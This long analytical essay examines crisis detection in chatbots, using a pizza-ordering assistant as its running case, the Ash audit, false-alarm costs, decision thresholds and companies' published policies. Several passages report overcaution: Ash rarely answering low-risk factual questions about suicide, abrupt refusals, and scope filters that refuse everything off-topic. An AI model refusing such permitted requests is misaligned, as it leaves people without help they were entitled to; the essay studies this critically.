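Businesses object to broad laws mainly because of the cost. Before SB 243 became law, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that plaintiffs might sue over any chatbot with human-like features that was not strictly limited to customer service. A large chain could pay for lawyers, protocols and annual reports, but a single restaurant might remove its chat window instead, which would not help customers in danger.

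A restaurant's assistant may also give out the wrong crisis numbers, since even products built for mental health have given numbers for the wrong country. A person who calls a number that doesn't work may not try again. This is a reason not to let an ordering assistant improvise, but it is a much weaker objection to a fixed message that somebody has checked.

Privacy is another reason for restraint. A crisis check scans messages for signs of a serious health problem, and its flags leave the shop with a record it would not otherwise hold. A customer ordering a pizza has not agreed to that, and might reasonably fear that the shop would sell or leak the record. The business can limit the harm by deleting flags quickly and keeping them out of marketing data. Businesses often store the conversation anyway, so removing the check would not make the customer's words private.

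JCOTS makes the broadest argument against exemptions. It concludes that the emotional harms of chatbots come from the underlying technology and from design features such as flattery and human-like behaviour, whether the product is a general chatbot, a tutor or a companion. This argument is persuasive for a tutor that a pupil talks to every evening, but weaker for a pizza assistant. The harms that JCOTS documents generally involved people who used a chatbot for intimacy or mental-health support, and few people use a pizza assistant for either.

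A better argument for including the pizza assistant is that the customer who jokes about a last supper was in danger before opening the chat. Companion laws mostly address harm that a chatbot may cause by drawing people into a relationship, and an exemption for customer service makes sense on those terms. But for this customer, it matters only whether the assistant notices and gives them a way to get help, not whether the product simulates friendship.

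The boundary is also hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* notes that one chatbot may provide customer support, answer general questions and hold broader conversations. Under a law that exempts bots used "only" for customer service, a company gains some legal safety by having its assistant refuse everything else. If the company does this with a scope filter that runs first, the exemption encourages a design that hides users' disclosures of danger.

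PatientAgentBench applies the opposite rule. An assistant that sees signs of a mental-health crisis must provide crisis resources "regardless of the conversation's primary topic", and one that does not gets the lowest safety score, even if it booked the appointment correctly. Vatanparvar and colleagues wrote this rule for health assistants, whose patients have more reason to expect such help than a restaurant's customers do. But an assistant needs no medical knowledge to follow the rule, because it only has to make a referral.

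Lawmakers could extend that one duty to customer-service bots without the protocols and annual reports that companion laws require. The business would have to run a crisis check on every message, including those its scope filter rejects, and show a correct local crisis resource when the check finds danger. How readily the check should respond is a separate decision. Many restaurants buy their chat windows from a software supplier, so placing the duty on the supplier might be cheaper because it could build the check once for all its customers.

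## Monitoring real users: what checks catch and what false alarms cost

Records of real conversations could show how often a crisis check flags people who are only joking and what happens to them afterwards, which simulated users cannot. Companies hold most of these records and publish little from them. Their publications give much better coverage of the danger that checks catch than of the people flagged by mistake.

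### An audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash

The most detailed audit is of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) drew 20,000 conversations at random from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot, which also helped fund the research of a fifth.

Ash has two layers of protection, which run side by side:

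1. The conversational model writes Ash's replies. Slingshot trained it to recognise suicidal thoughts and self-injury and to give out crisis resources such as the 988 number.
2. A separate classifier reads the user's messages. Its fast first stage picks out anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model then tries to weed out the false alarms. If the second stage confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

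To audit both layers, Stamatis and colleagues had a judge model read each conversation four times. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings that had to raise a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
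| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Left for psychologists to review | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-injury | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resource given | 3 | 0 |

The conversational model was clearly useful as a second layer, because it gave a crisis resource in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed. Even if all 456 conversations that the classifier flagged were real cases, it found only about 85% of the cases in this table.

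All three complete misses concerned self-injury. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, the user said in feedback that their urge to self-harm had gone away after they talked to Ash. The audit counts that conversation as a failure because it measures whether the user received a crisis resource, which is easier to check than whether the conversation helped.

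Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 misses in 800 flagged conversations. But the psychologists found no danger in 264 of those conversations. Of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, 3 (3.75%) received no crisis resource from either layer.

The table also shows that false alarms create work users never see. In September, 84% of conversations that reached the psychologists contained no suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The reviewers could not keep up, so for December the team required three readings instead of one to raise a flag.

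### The random sample of 600

Auditing only the conversations the judge flagged cannot reveal the cases it missed, so clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000. They did this without seeing the judge's or the classifier's results.

They found six conversations that contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, so its positive predictive value was 6 / 11, or 54.5%, and its specificity was 589 / 594, or 99.2%. Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

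The judge found all six cases, but six is too few to estimate its sensitivity precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%, so the judge could miss nearly half of all cases. Its positive predictive value is also uncertain, with an interval from about 23% to 83%, and would be lower at a shop where danger is rarer.

The five false alarms came from the judge, which reviewed stored conversations. The banners users saw came from the classifier, and the paper doesn't report how many appeared to people who were in no danger. The clinicians also had only the text of the conversations to assess.

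### Rules for hyperbole, and a private code

The paper prints the judge's instructions, which tell it not to flag exaggerations such as "I could die of embarrassment" or "I'm dead tired". The judge should also not flag "I can't do this anymore" if the user could be talking about a job or a relationship, unless something else in the conversation points to death. "Byee" appears in a list of harmless things that can set off the detection system.

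In doubtful cases, the judge should lean towards flagging if it sees a worrying pattern and against flagging if it doesn't. One sign is a user testing how Ash reacts to topics related to death.

Under these rules the judge would probably not flag the last-supper pizza order, which is a single ambiguous remark. That makes sense for Ash, because the judge can read the whole session and a summary of earlier ones, but a pizza order is usually too short for a pattern to form. The instructions also treat a promise not to act on suicidal thoughts as strongly reassuring, although most patients in the study Song and colleagues cite had denied such thoughts shortly before they died by suicide.

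One Ash user invented a private code. Shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for the level of risk, with black for "intensely thinking of it" and red for "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not trigger, because the messages no longer mentioned suicide or self-harm. The conversational model interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

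A stranger would have taken those messages for a game. Even a crisis check that reads the whole conversation would miss a customer who explained the code to one shop's assistant and then used it with another shop's.

Ash is so cautious that it rarely gives direct answers even to low-risk questions about suicide. Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions on the subject to the conversational model, without the classifier. Clinicians had rated four of them as the least risky, including how many Americans die by suicide each year. Ash answered those four directly about 5% of the time, while GPT-5 always did. Ash answered directly 25% of the time when asked which online resources are best for someone with suicidal thoughts, compared with 74% to 100% for six general models. The researchers acknowledge that Ash may be avoiding the subject indiscriminately. A student writing an essay would find this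 tiresome, and someone looking for help might give up.

### How many users are in danger

Six of 600 Ash conversations (1%) contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. This is one of the few published base rates that clinicians have checked, but with so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.2%. The rate is strikingly low for a product that people open to talk about their mental health.

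OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is still the main source of figures for general chatbots. It includes estimates for psychosis, mania and emotional dependence, as well as the suicide estimates mentioned earlier.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Not given |
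| Explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent | Not given | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users appear in more than one row. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change substantially as its methods improved, and said in a footnote that it had to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It did not publish its detection system's error rates, which matter a great deal for events this rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 2,000 would give a figure of 0.05% even if no user was in danger.

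OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, but gave no new estimate.

### Banners for fiction and notes for later chats

Anthropic's classifier on Claude.ai triggers the same banner for fiction centred on suicide as for possible suicidal thoughts, so it partly avoids having to tell them apart. Under Anthropic's published protocol, someone who asks how to help a friend in distress also sees the banner, which links to services in the user's region.

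A novelist may not need the banner, but can keep writing and isn't accused of anything. Because the response is so mild, little harm is done if the classifier is wrong about who is behind the fiction. The same approach would work if someone asked the pizza assistant for a story about a man's last pizza. It would help less with the last-supper order, which doesn't centre on suicide.

Anthropic says it regularly evaluates its detection systems, but it has not published their sensitivity, their false alarm rate or the share of people who use the banner. It has published a test in which newer models took over partway through real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, sometimes after an older model had responded badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. People who press a feedback button may not be typical users.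 In a test with teenage accounts, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude gave crisis resources and was not diverted when testers tried to change the subject.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. Since 2026, ChatGPT has kept "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that it can consult in later chats for a limited time. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

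These notes could help ChatGPT understand a joke that makes sense only to someone who remembers last week's conversation. But if a note recorded a joke as a threat, it could also make ChatGPT wary of the user in later chats. OpenAI found that people had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes. That is reassuring about the average user, but it doesn't measure what happens to someone whose note is wrong.

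### Alerts about tweets and schoolwork

The instructions for Ash's judge call false positives "deeply harmful". The evidence for this is stronger for some responses to an alert than for others. Journalists have counted false alarms in a school district, and economists have measured what happens after involuntary hospital stays. So far, the only evidence that a switched model or a sudden refusal causes harm comes from people's own accounts.

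In October 2014 Samaritans launched an app called Radar. It scanned the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed and emailed the subscriber when it found a phrase such as "hate myself" or "tired of being alone". Radar did not notify the people who wrote the tweets. With a few thousand subscribers, it monitored more than a million accounts. Samaritans said the app was not yet good at recognising jokes and sarcasm.

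Critics, many of whom had mental-health problems themselves, pointed out that a bully or an abusive former partner could subscribe and learn when someone was at their lowest. Some people said they had locked their accounts or stopped tweeting about how they felt. Samaritans suspended Radar nine days after launch and later closed it permanently. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, concluded that the app was unlikely to have complied with the law.

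No one published a count of Radar's false alarms, and the abuse that critics feared was possible but undocumented. But their objection also applied to correct alerts, which could do harm because they went to a third person whom the writer had not chosen. By contrast, a check-in question from the pizza assistant goes only to the customer.

American schools use similar software on a much larger scale. Products such as Gaggle and GoGuardian scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices, and alert staff to signs of suicide or violence. In August 2025 the Associated Press reported on a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose classmates had teased her by calling her Mexican. She replied in a chat with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother, officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight, and a court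 later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

The software correctly flagged the sentence as alarming. The harm came afterwards, because state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left a teacher little room to ask the girl what she meant. Gaggle's chief executive told the Associated Press that he wished the school had treated the incident as a teachable moment.

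The same investigation produced one of the few counts of false alarms. Gaggle raised about 1,200 alerts in ten months in the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, and officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 came from homework. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases in which the authorities held a child for psychiatric assessment without consent. That figure doesn't show how many of the children were in danger.

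Fiction causes false alarms as well. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that police had gone to a 17-year-old's home at night over a poem she had written years earlier. It also reported that an alert had brought an officer to the home of another girl, who had already harmed herself that night, in time to get her to hospital. Nobody has published how many visits of each kind there are. RAND researchers interviewed school staff and others in 2023 and heard that the monitoring software had identified pupils whom adults would otherwise have missed. However, they found little evidence on whether it prevented suicides.

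### Switched models and abrupt refusals

A false alarm in a chatbot usually does much less harm, because it only changes how the chatbot talks. In September, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun routing conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which apply safety rules more consistently.

Within weeks, users were complaining online that ChatGPT had switched models during conversations that were merely emotional, affectionate or playful. Many preferred the warmer style of GPT-4o, an older model, and objected to losing it without notice. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models for individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics, and said ChatGPT would identify the active model if asked. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that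 mental-health restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental-health problems.

These complaints show that false alarms happened and annoyed people, but not how often they happened, because users who did not notice a switch, or were glad of it, had no reason to post. OpenAI estimated that its changes as a whole made replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards 65% less common. It published no estimate of how many harmless conversations it had rerouted.

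Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that a sudden refusal can hurt someone already in distress, which they call "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They draw on psychotherapy, where clients may feel abandoned if a therapist ends treatment without preparing them. People can also come to rely on a chatbot, they argue, so a scripted "I can't continue this conversation" may feel like rejection and discourage them from seeking help elsewhere.

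The paper is labelled a viewpoint, and its evidence is thin. It contains one anonymised social-media post, from a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" until a safety warning interrupted, and some quotations from earlier research. Nobody has compared people who received an abrupt refusal with people who received a gentler one. The idea is still plausible, and a company could test it by randomly varying the wording of refusals and recording who writes back.

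As an alternative, Ni and Yang propose that the chatbot refuse in stages. It would acknowledge the person's feelings, explain the limit in plain language, say that it is not the person's fault and offer at least two ways forward. The full sequence is too long for a pizza assistant, but the assistant could say "I can only take orders here, and I don't want to leave you with nothing" and give a helpline number in two lines.

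The question will soon affect more people. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working on having ChatGPT end some chats in which a person seems fixated on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Some people who seem fixated on violence will be writing thrillers or making dark jokes.

### Unwanted police visits

The most serious false alarms bring police to someone's home. The 988 Lifeline, whose staff can ask callers questions before deciding whether to call emergency services, says fewer than 2% of its contacts involve those services. Software has also prompted police visits. Facebook began scanning posts for suicide risk in 2017, and a year later Mark Zuckerberg said the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people.

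The *New York Times* examined several of the resulting police reports in 2018. In one, a woman in Ohio told officers that she was not thinking of suicide, but they told her she had to go to hospital, either willingly or in custody. She may have been hiding the truth, or the alert may have been a false alarm. Facebook did not publish figures showing how often each happens.

Nev Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 young people in the United States who had been hospitalised against their will. Most said the experience had damaged their trust, and some had since kept suicidal feelings to themselves. Someone hospitalised because of a joke to a chatbot might well stop joking and say nothing at all. The sample wasn't random, so the interviews can't establish how common these effects are.

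The best measurement of harm comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where some doctors hospitalise patients more readily than others and chance largely decides which doctor a patient sees. In *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), the economists Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy used this variation to estimate the effect of hospitalisation. Among patients whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would not, being hospitalised roughly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose in the following three months.

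That result applies only to borderline cases. For people in obvious danger, a hospital stay may save lives. The result also doesn't cover the effects of the police visit that may lead to the stay. But people flagged over an ambiguous joke are likely to be borderline cases, so the finding is a strong reason not to let software start that process on its own.

Welfare visits can also turn violent. About a fifth of the people American police have shot dead since 2015 had a known mental illness, by the *Washington Post*'s count. Nobody keeps a national count of welfare visits, so the risk per visit is unknown. Nobody has published a study of visits that began with a chatbot.

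### The account that OpenAI did not report

All these costs argue for caution before calling the police. In 2026 OpenAI faced the opposite accusation, over a danger to other people.

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company's vice-president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had examined the account and that OpenAI had shut it down (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting.

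The crisis check worked, and the dispute is about how people responded to its flag. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the account. Some wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leadership overruled them. Altman apologised to the town in April.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that 30 people who were at the school during the shooting sued OpenAI in September. Their complaints allege that public-relations officials overrode the safety team, which OpenAI flatly denies. British Columbia sued the company the same month, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

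The deaths were terrible, but nobody can show that a report in June 2025 would have prevented them. Hindsight also affects how people judge this case, as it affects what bereaved relatives remember. Neither O'Leary's letter nor Bond's article quotes the flagged conversations, so readers can't judge whether they looked like a plan, a fantasy or fiction at the time.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes the old standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote that reviewers now allow for users who never mention a target, a method or a time, and that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new protocol. Canada's AI minister also said the company would recheck old cases, but OpenAI did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

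A looser standard will catch more people like the Tumbler Ridge killer, but also more people who write violent stories or make threats they don't mean, because vague plans and idle jokes both lack detail. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* that people discuss violence in fictional, historical and personal ways as well as dangerous ones. Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues that companies should be more open about how they decide, and not simply report more users to the police.

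One referral that became public was well founded. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *USA Today* report, describes a man in Florida who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI alerted the FBI. Police found that he had also been harassing and threatening her directly, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges. An officer who read the messages thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than venting. But the officer could check the messages against the woman's account and her screenshots, which a company reading only the chat cannot do.

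OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That would be about one referral for every four million users if OpenAI still had the roughly 800 million weekly users it had a year earlier. A consultant's blog post, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), says that Anthropic also reported users twice within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so.

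Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison. It also gave no breakdown, so nobody outside the company knows how many of the 200 people were dangerous and how many were questioned by police over a joke or a short story. OpenAI plans to begin regular reports in early 2027. These would be far more useful if they included counts of what the police found, rather than only a total.

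## Choosing when to respond and how strongly

After a crisis check flags a conversation, a business could send the customer a one-line question or ask the police to visit them. A mistaken question does the customer very little harm, but a mistaken police visit can do a great deal, so the two responses need different thresholds.

### How often a flag would be right

Suppose that a pizza chain runs a check as accurate as the judge model in the Ash audit, for which Stamatis and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.16%. Suppose also that 1 conversation in 10,000 contains real danger. That base rate is an assumption, a hundredth of the rate in Ash's random sample, because nobody has published a figure for a shop. In a million conversations:

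- 100 contain real danger, and the check flags all of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the check wrongly flags 0.84% of these, or about 8,400.
- The positive predictive value is therefore 100 / 8,500, or about 1.2%.

On Ash, where danger was a hundred times as common, 54.5% of the judge's flags were right.

A flag raises the probability of danger from 0.01% to 1.2%, but the odds are still 84 to 1 that the customer is fine. A shop with 200 chats a day would get about 620 flags a year, and seven would be correct.

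### A threshold for each response

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged customer is in danger. Let *b* be the benefit of a response to someone in danger, and *c* its cost to someone who is not. On average, the response does *pb* of good and (1 − *p*)*c* of harm, so it is worthwhile when

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*

which rearranges to

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *b*)

Let the burden of one needless check-in question be *c* = 1, and assume *b* = 1,000, which means the business would ask up to 1,000 joking customers a slightly awkward question to reach one customer in danger. The threshold is then 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%. A flag that is right 1.2% of the time is well above that.

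If a mistaken police visit is as bad as 500 needless questions and *b* is still 1,000, the threshold for calling the police is 500 / 1,500, or about 33%, so the flag alone is far from enough to justify the call.

Nobody has measured these harms and benefits, but asking the question can be justified without exact values. At odds of 84 to 1, asking is worthwhile as long as *b* is more than 84 times *c*. The threshold for calling the police is less certain and could easily be higher. If a mistaken visit is as bad as 5,000 needless questions, the threshold rises to 83%. The Allegheny County study suggests that for borderline patients, the forced hospital stay that may follow does more harm than good. If *b* is negative, calling the police isn't worthwhile at any probability.

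The formula compares a response with doing nothing. To choose between two responses, *c* and *b* should be the extra cost and extra benefit of the stronger one. Sending police to someone who is already talking to a crisis line may add little benefit, which raises the threshold.

### The check-in question as a second test

The customer's answer also gives the business new evidence. In an invented example, 60% of flagged customers in danger admit that they are not all right, and 2% of those who were joking say the same, perhaps to keep the joke going.

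| | Say they are not OK | Say they are fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In danger | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Joking | 168 | 8,232 | 8,400 |
| Total | 228 | 8,272 | 8,500 |
| Share in danger | 26% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

One short question has been enough to separate a small group, where about a quarter of people are in danger, from a large group where hardly anyone is in danger.

The closest evidence on how people answer when a service checks on them comes from Koko, an anonymous online platform where users post about stressful situations and support one another. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock) studied 1,580 users whose posts had triggered Koko's crisis classifier in 2017. Koko messaged them at once, asked what was troubling them most and let them say that the classifier had made a mistake. Most (65.5%)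 acknowledged a crisis.

In China, researchers sent direct messages to 12,486 social media users whose comments a model had flagged as suicidal. *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)* reports that 4,318 of them completed an assessment. Of the 1,403 who gave valid answers, about 90% said they had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves.

Neither figure can replace the assumed 60%, which applies only to people truly in danger. Both figures describe people a classifier had flagged, some of them by mistake. In addition, Koko's users had come to talk about their troubles, and the Chinese respondents were the minority who chose to answer.

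The Chinese study also shows that many people don't reply. A pizza customer may pay and close the window. If people in danger and people who are joking are equally likely not to reply, silence leaves the probability at 1.2%.

### Why a denial does not close the matter

With these numbers, a customer who says they are fine has a 0.5% chance of being in danger. That is low, but nearly 50 times the rate among all customers, because 40 of the 100 people in danger gave the same answer as the people who were joking.

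Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist who used to run the US National Institute of Mental Health, notes in *Chatbot Safety* that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked, even by clinicians with good screening tools. The true share could be higher.

At Koko, 281 of the flagged users said the classifier had made a mistake. Among those who also answered a follow-up message some hours later, 40.7% reported using a crisis service in the meantime, about the same proportion as among everyone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues had kept these users in the trial because they suspected that people might deny a crisis for the same reasons they avoid help, such as fear of the police.

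The 40.7% comes from only about 110 people, some of whom may have opened a link out of curiosity. Some of the denials were probably true. From earlier tests of the classifier, the researchers expected about 150 of the 1,580 flags to be wrong. But their published error rates imply that roughly a fifth of the posts in those tests were crises, while Koko flagged only 5.4% of the users who posted during the study. With fewer real crises, more of the flags would have been wrong, as they would be for a pizza shop's assistant.

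Someone may also deny being in danger to one listener and admit it to another. Sophie Rottenberg, who confided in ChatGPT but not in her therapist, also hid her suicidal thoughts from her parents and her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

After a denial, it is better for the assistant to accept the answer and keep the flag until the conversation ends, even though the threshold rule, strictly applied, would allow it to ask again, since 0.5% is above 0.1%. Repeating the question does more harm than asking it the first time, because it shows the customer that the assistant doesn't believe them. It is also less useful, because someone who has just hidden the truth will probably hide it again. If the customer then asks how to leave the rest of their loyalty points to a friend, the assistant has two odd remarks to go on and a good reason to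 ask more directly.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one number at a time. The specificities of 98.1% and 99.7% and the sensitivity of 54.1% are limits of the 95% confidence intervals in the Ash audit. The 22% is the share of patients who had not denied suicidal thoughts in the study that Song and colleagues cite. The other changes are invented.

| Change | Danger after a flag | After "not OK" | After "fine" |
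|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 26% | 0.5% |
| Base rate of 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 78% | 4.6% |
| Base rate of 1 in 100,000 | 0.12% | 3.4% | 0.05% |
| Specificity of 98.1% | 0.5% | 14% | 0.2% |
| Specificity of 99.7% | 3.2% | 50% | 1.3% |
| Sensitivity of 54.1% | 0.6% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Only 22% of people in danger admit it | 1.2% | 12% | 0.9% |
| 10% of jokers say they are not OK | 1.2% | 6.7% | 0.5% |

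The probability of danger after a flag stays above the 0.1% threshold in every row, though only just when danger is as rare as 1 in 100,000. Asking is therefore the most reliable part of the scheme. The probability of danger after a "not OK" answer is much less certain, ranging from 3.4% to 78%. It depends heavily on how many people who are joking also answer "not OK", which nobody has counted. A business could find out by keeping an anonymous tally of the answers and what followed.

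The Ash judge's accuracy may not carry over to a pizza shop's assistant. Most pizza conversations are about toppings and delivery times, which should be easier to clear than conversations about mental health, so specificity could be higher. But the judge, following its instructions, would probably not have flagged the last-supper order. A check that flags such jokes would raise more false alarms, and no check is likely to catch every disguised disclosure.

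### A ladder of four responses

A business can use these thresholds to order its responses from mildest to strongest. The harms below are assumed, with one needless question counting as 1, and *b* is 1,000 throughout.

| Response | Assumed cost of a false alarm | Threshold | When the example justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in register and ask | 1 | 0.1% | After a flag |
| Offer a verified local crisis resource | 20 | 2% | After "not OK" |
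| Hand over to a person | 100 | 9% | After "not OK" |
| Call emergency services | 500 | 33% | Not on that answer alone |

Staying in register means keeping the assistant's usual tone, so that the question sounds like part of the same conversation. The assistant can drop the jokes for a sentence without sounding clinical.

The crisis resource should be a fixed, checked message with a link the customer can tap. A small permanent link beside the order confirmation bothers someone who was joking much less than a message about suicide, so the business could show the link even to customers who never answer the question.

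The third response is to bring in a member of staff or, when nobody is on duty, a crisis counsellor. Clinicians distinguish giving someone a phone number from a "warm handoff", in which the first helper connects the person directly to the next one. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. Those patients attended a clinic with mental-health services on site. A pizza chain has no such services, but it can keep the chat open while the customer contacts a crisis line and tell staff what has happened so that the customer doesn't have to repeat it.

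A person, not the software, should decide whether to call emergency services. A vague admission of distress is not enough to justify a call. A customer who says they have hurt themselves or are about to has given far stronger evidence of danger than one who makes a joke and adds "not really". The assistant should immediately tell them to ring the local emergency number, which does little harm if the assistant is wrong, and should alert staff if there are any.

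The assistant doesn't have to start with the mildest response. In a study by Burnap and colleagues, readers judged about three in ten explicit tweets about suicide to be possibly serious, excluding news and campaigns. When the probability is that high, the assistant should offer the crisis resource in the same message as its question. If a user reports chest pain, it should give the emergency number straight away. When the danger may be a violent partner who can see the screen, it should word even its first question so that it would look innocent to the partner.

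The psychologist Ursula Whiteside makes a similar proposal for general chatbots in Psychiatric Times (2025). She would have the chatbot first work out whether someone plans to act today or has thoughts that come and go, and respond accordingly. In an acute crisis, it would offer to connect the person with 988 and help them through the next ten minutes.

### How the pizza order might continue

A customer writes, "One large margherita for my last supper lol, no need to save leftovers." The assistant replies, "One large margherita coming up. The last supper bit made me want to check, though. Are you OK tonight?" This reply confirms the order and names the remark that prompted the question. Adding "or is it just a diet?" would invite a denial.

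Suppose it was a joke. The customer answers, "haha yes, keto starts tomorrow." The assistant says, "Then let's make this one count. Extra cheese?" It doesn't add a helpline number, because a 0.5% chance of danger is below the 2% threshold. The detour added one line for the customer to read and one to type.

Suppose instead that the customer answers, "not really tbh." They have admitted that something is wrong but not what, so the assistant asks plainly, "I'm glad you told me. Are you thinking about suicide?" If the customer says yes, the program displays the fixed message with a link to call or text 988, and the assistant adds, "I'm only a pizza bot, but there are people at 988 right now who are good at this. Could you call or text them while this chat stays open?" It also asks whether the customer is in immediate danger and gives 911 as the number to call if they are. The program alerts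 a staff member if any are on duty.

The pizza can still come, since cancelling it would punish the customer for being honest.

The customer may well refuse the helpline. If so, the assistant shouldn't drop the subject or keep pasting the number. It can ask what puts them off. If they dislike phone calls, they can text. If they think their problem isn't serious enough, it can say that the line also takes people who are unsure. If they don't want to talk to a stranger, it can ask whether they could message a friend. It should not promise that nobody will call the police unless the business and the crisis line can both keep that promise.

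### What AI companies do now

Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* (June 2026) sorts current practice into six common types of response, based on a workshop with company representatives and the nonprofit's own analysis. Saltz and Leibowicz compared the companies' public policies as of February 2026 for the same workshop.

| Company | Published response to suicide or self-harm |
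|---|---|
| Anthropic | A classifier triggers a banner with crisis resources |
| DeepSeek | No public policy found |
| Google | Gemini redirects high-probability cases to crisis resources without continuing the conversation |
| Meta | Developers who use Llama decide whether to turn on blocking or banners |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT acknowledges feelings, suggests grounding exercises and points to crisis lines |
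| xAI | Grok shares crisis resources, reportedly inconsistently |

Most of these policies match the second response on the ladder. Google's is what clinicians call a hard stop, which abruptly ends the conversation with a referral. Users tend to find this dismissive. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected users directly to a human helper or called the police over self-harm. The table lists what companies say they do, so it doesn't show how often users receive these responses.

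OpenAI has since added a form of the third response. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name someone for the company to alert. If OpenAI's systems detect a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour, and decide whether to send the alert.

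The feature works only for people who set it up beforehand. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer created a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it by voice, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures. A pizza chain can't expect customers to nominate a friend before they order, and an hour is longer than most deliveries take.

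Current models also respond unevenly after the first referral. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each opened with a plain statement, ranging from a wish not to wake up to an intention to die that day. The chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7% of first replies and also asked about the user's safety in 73%.

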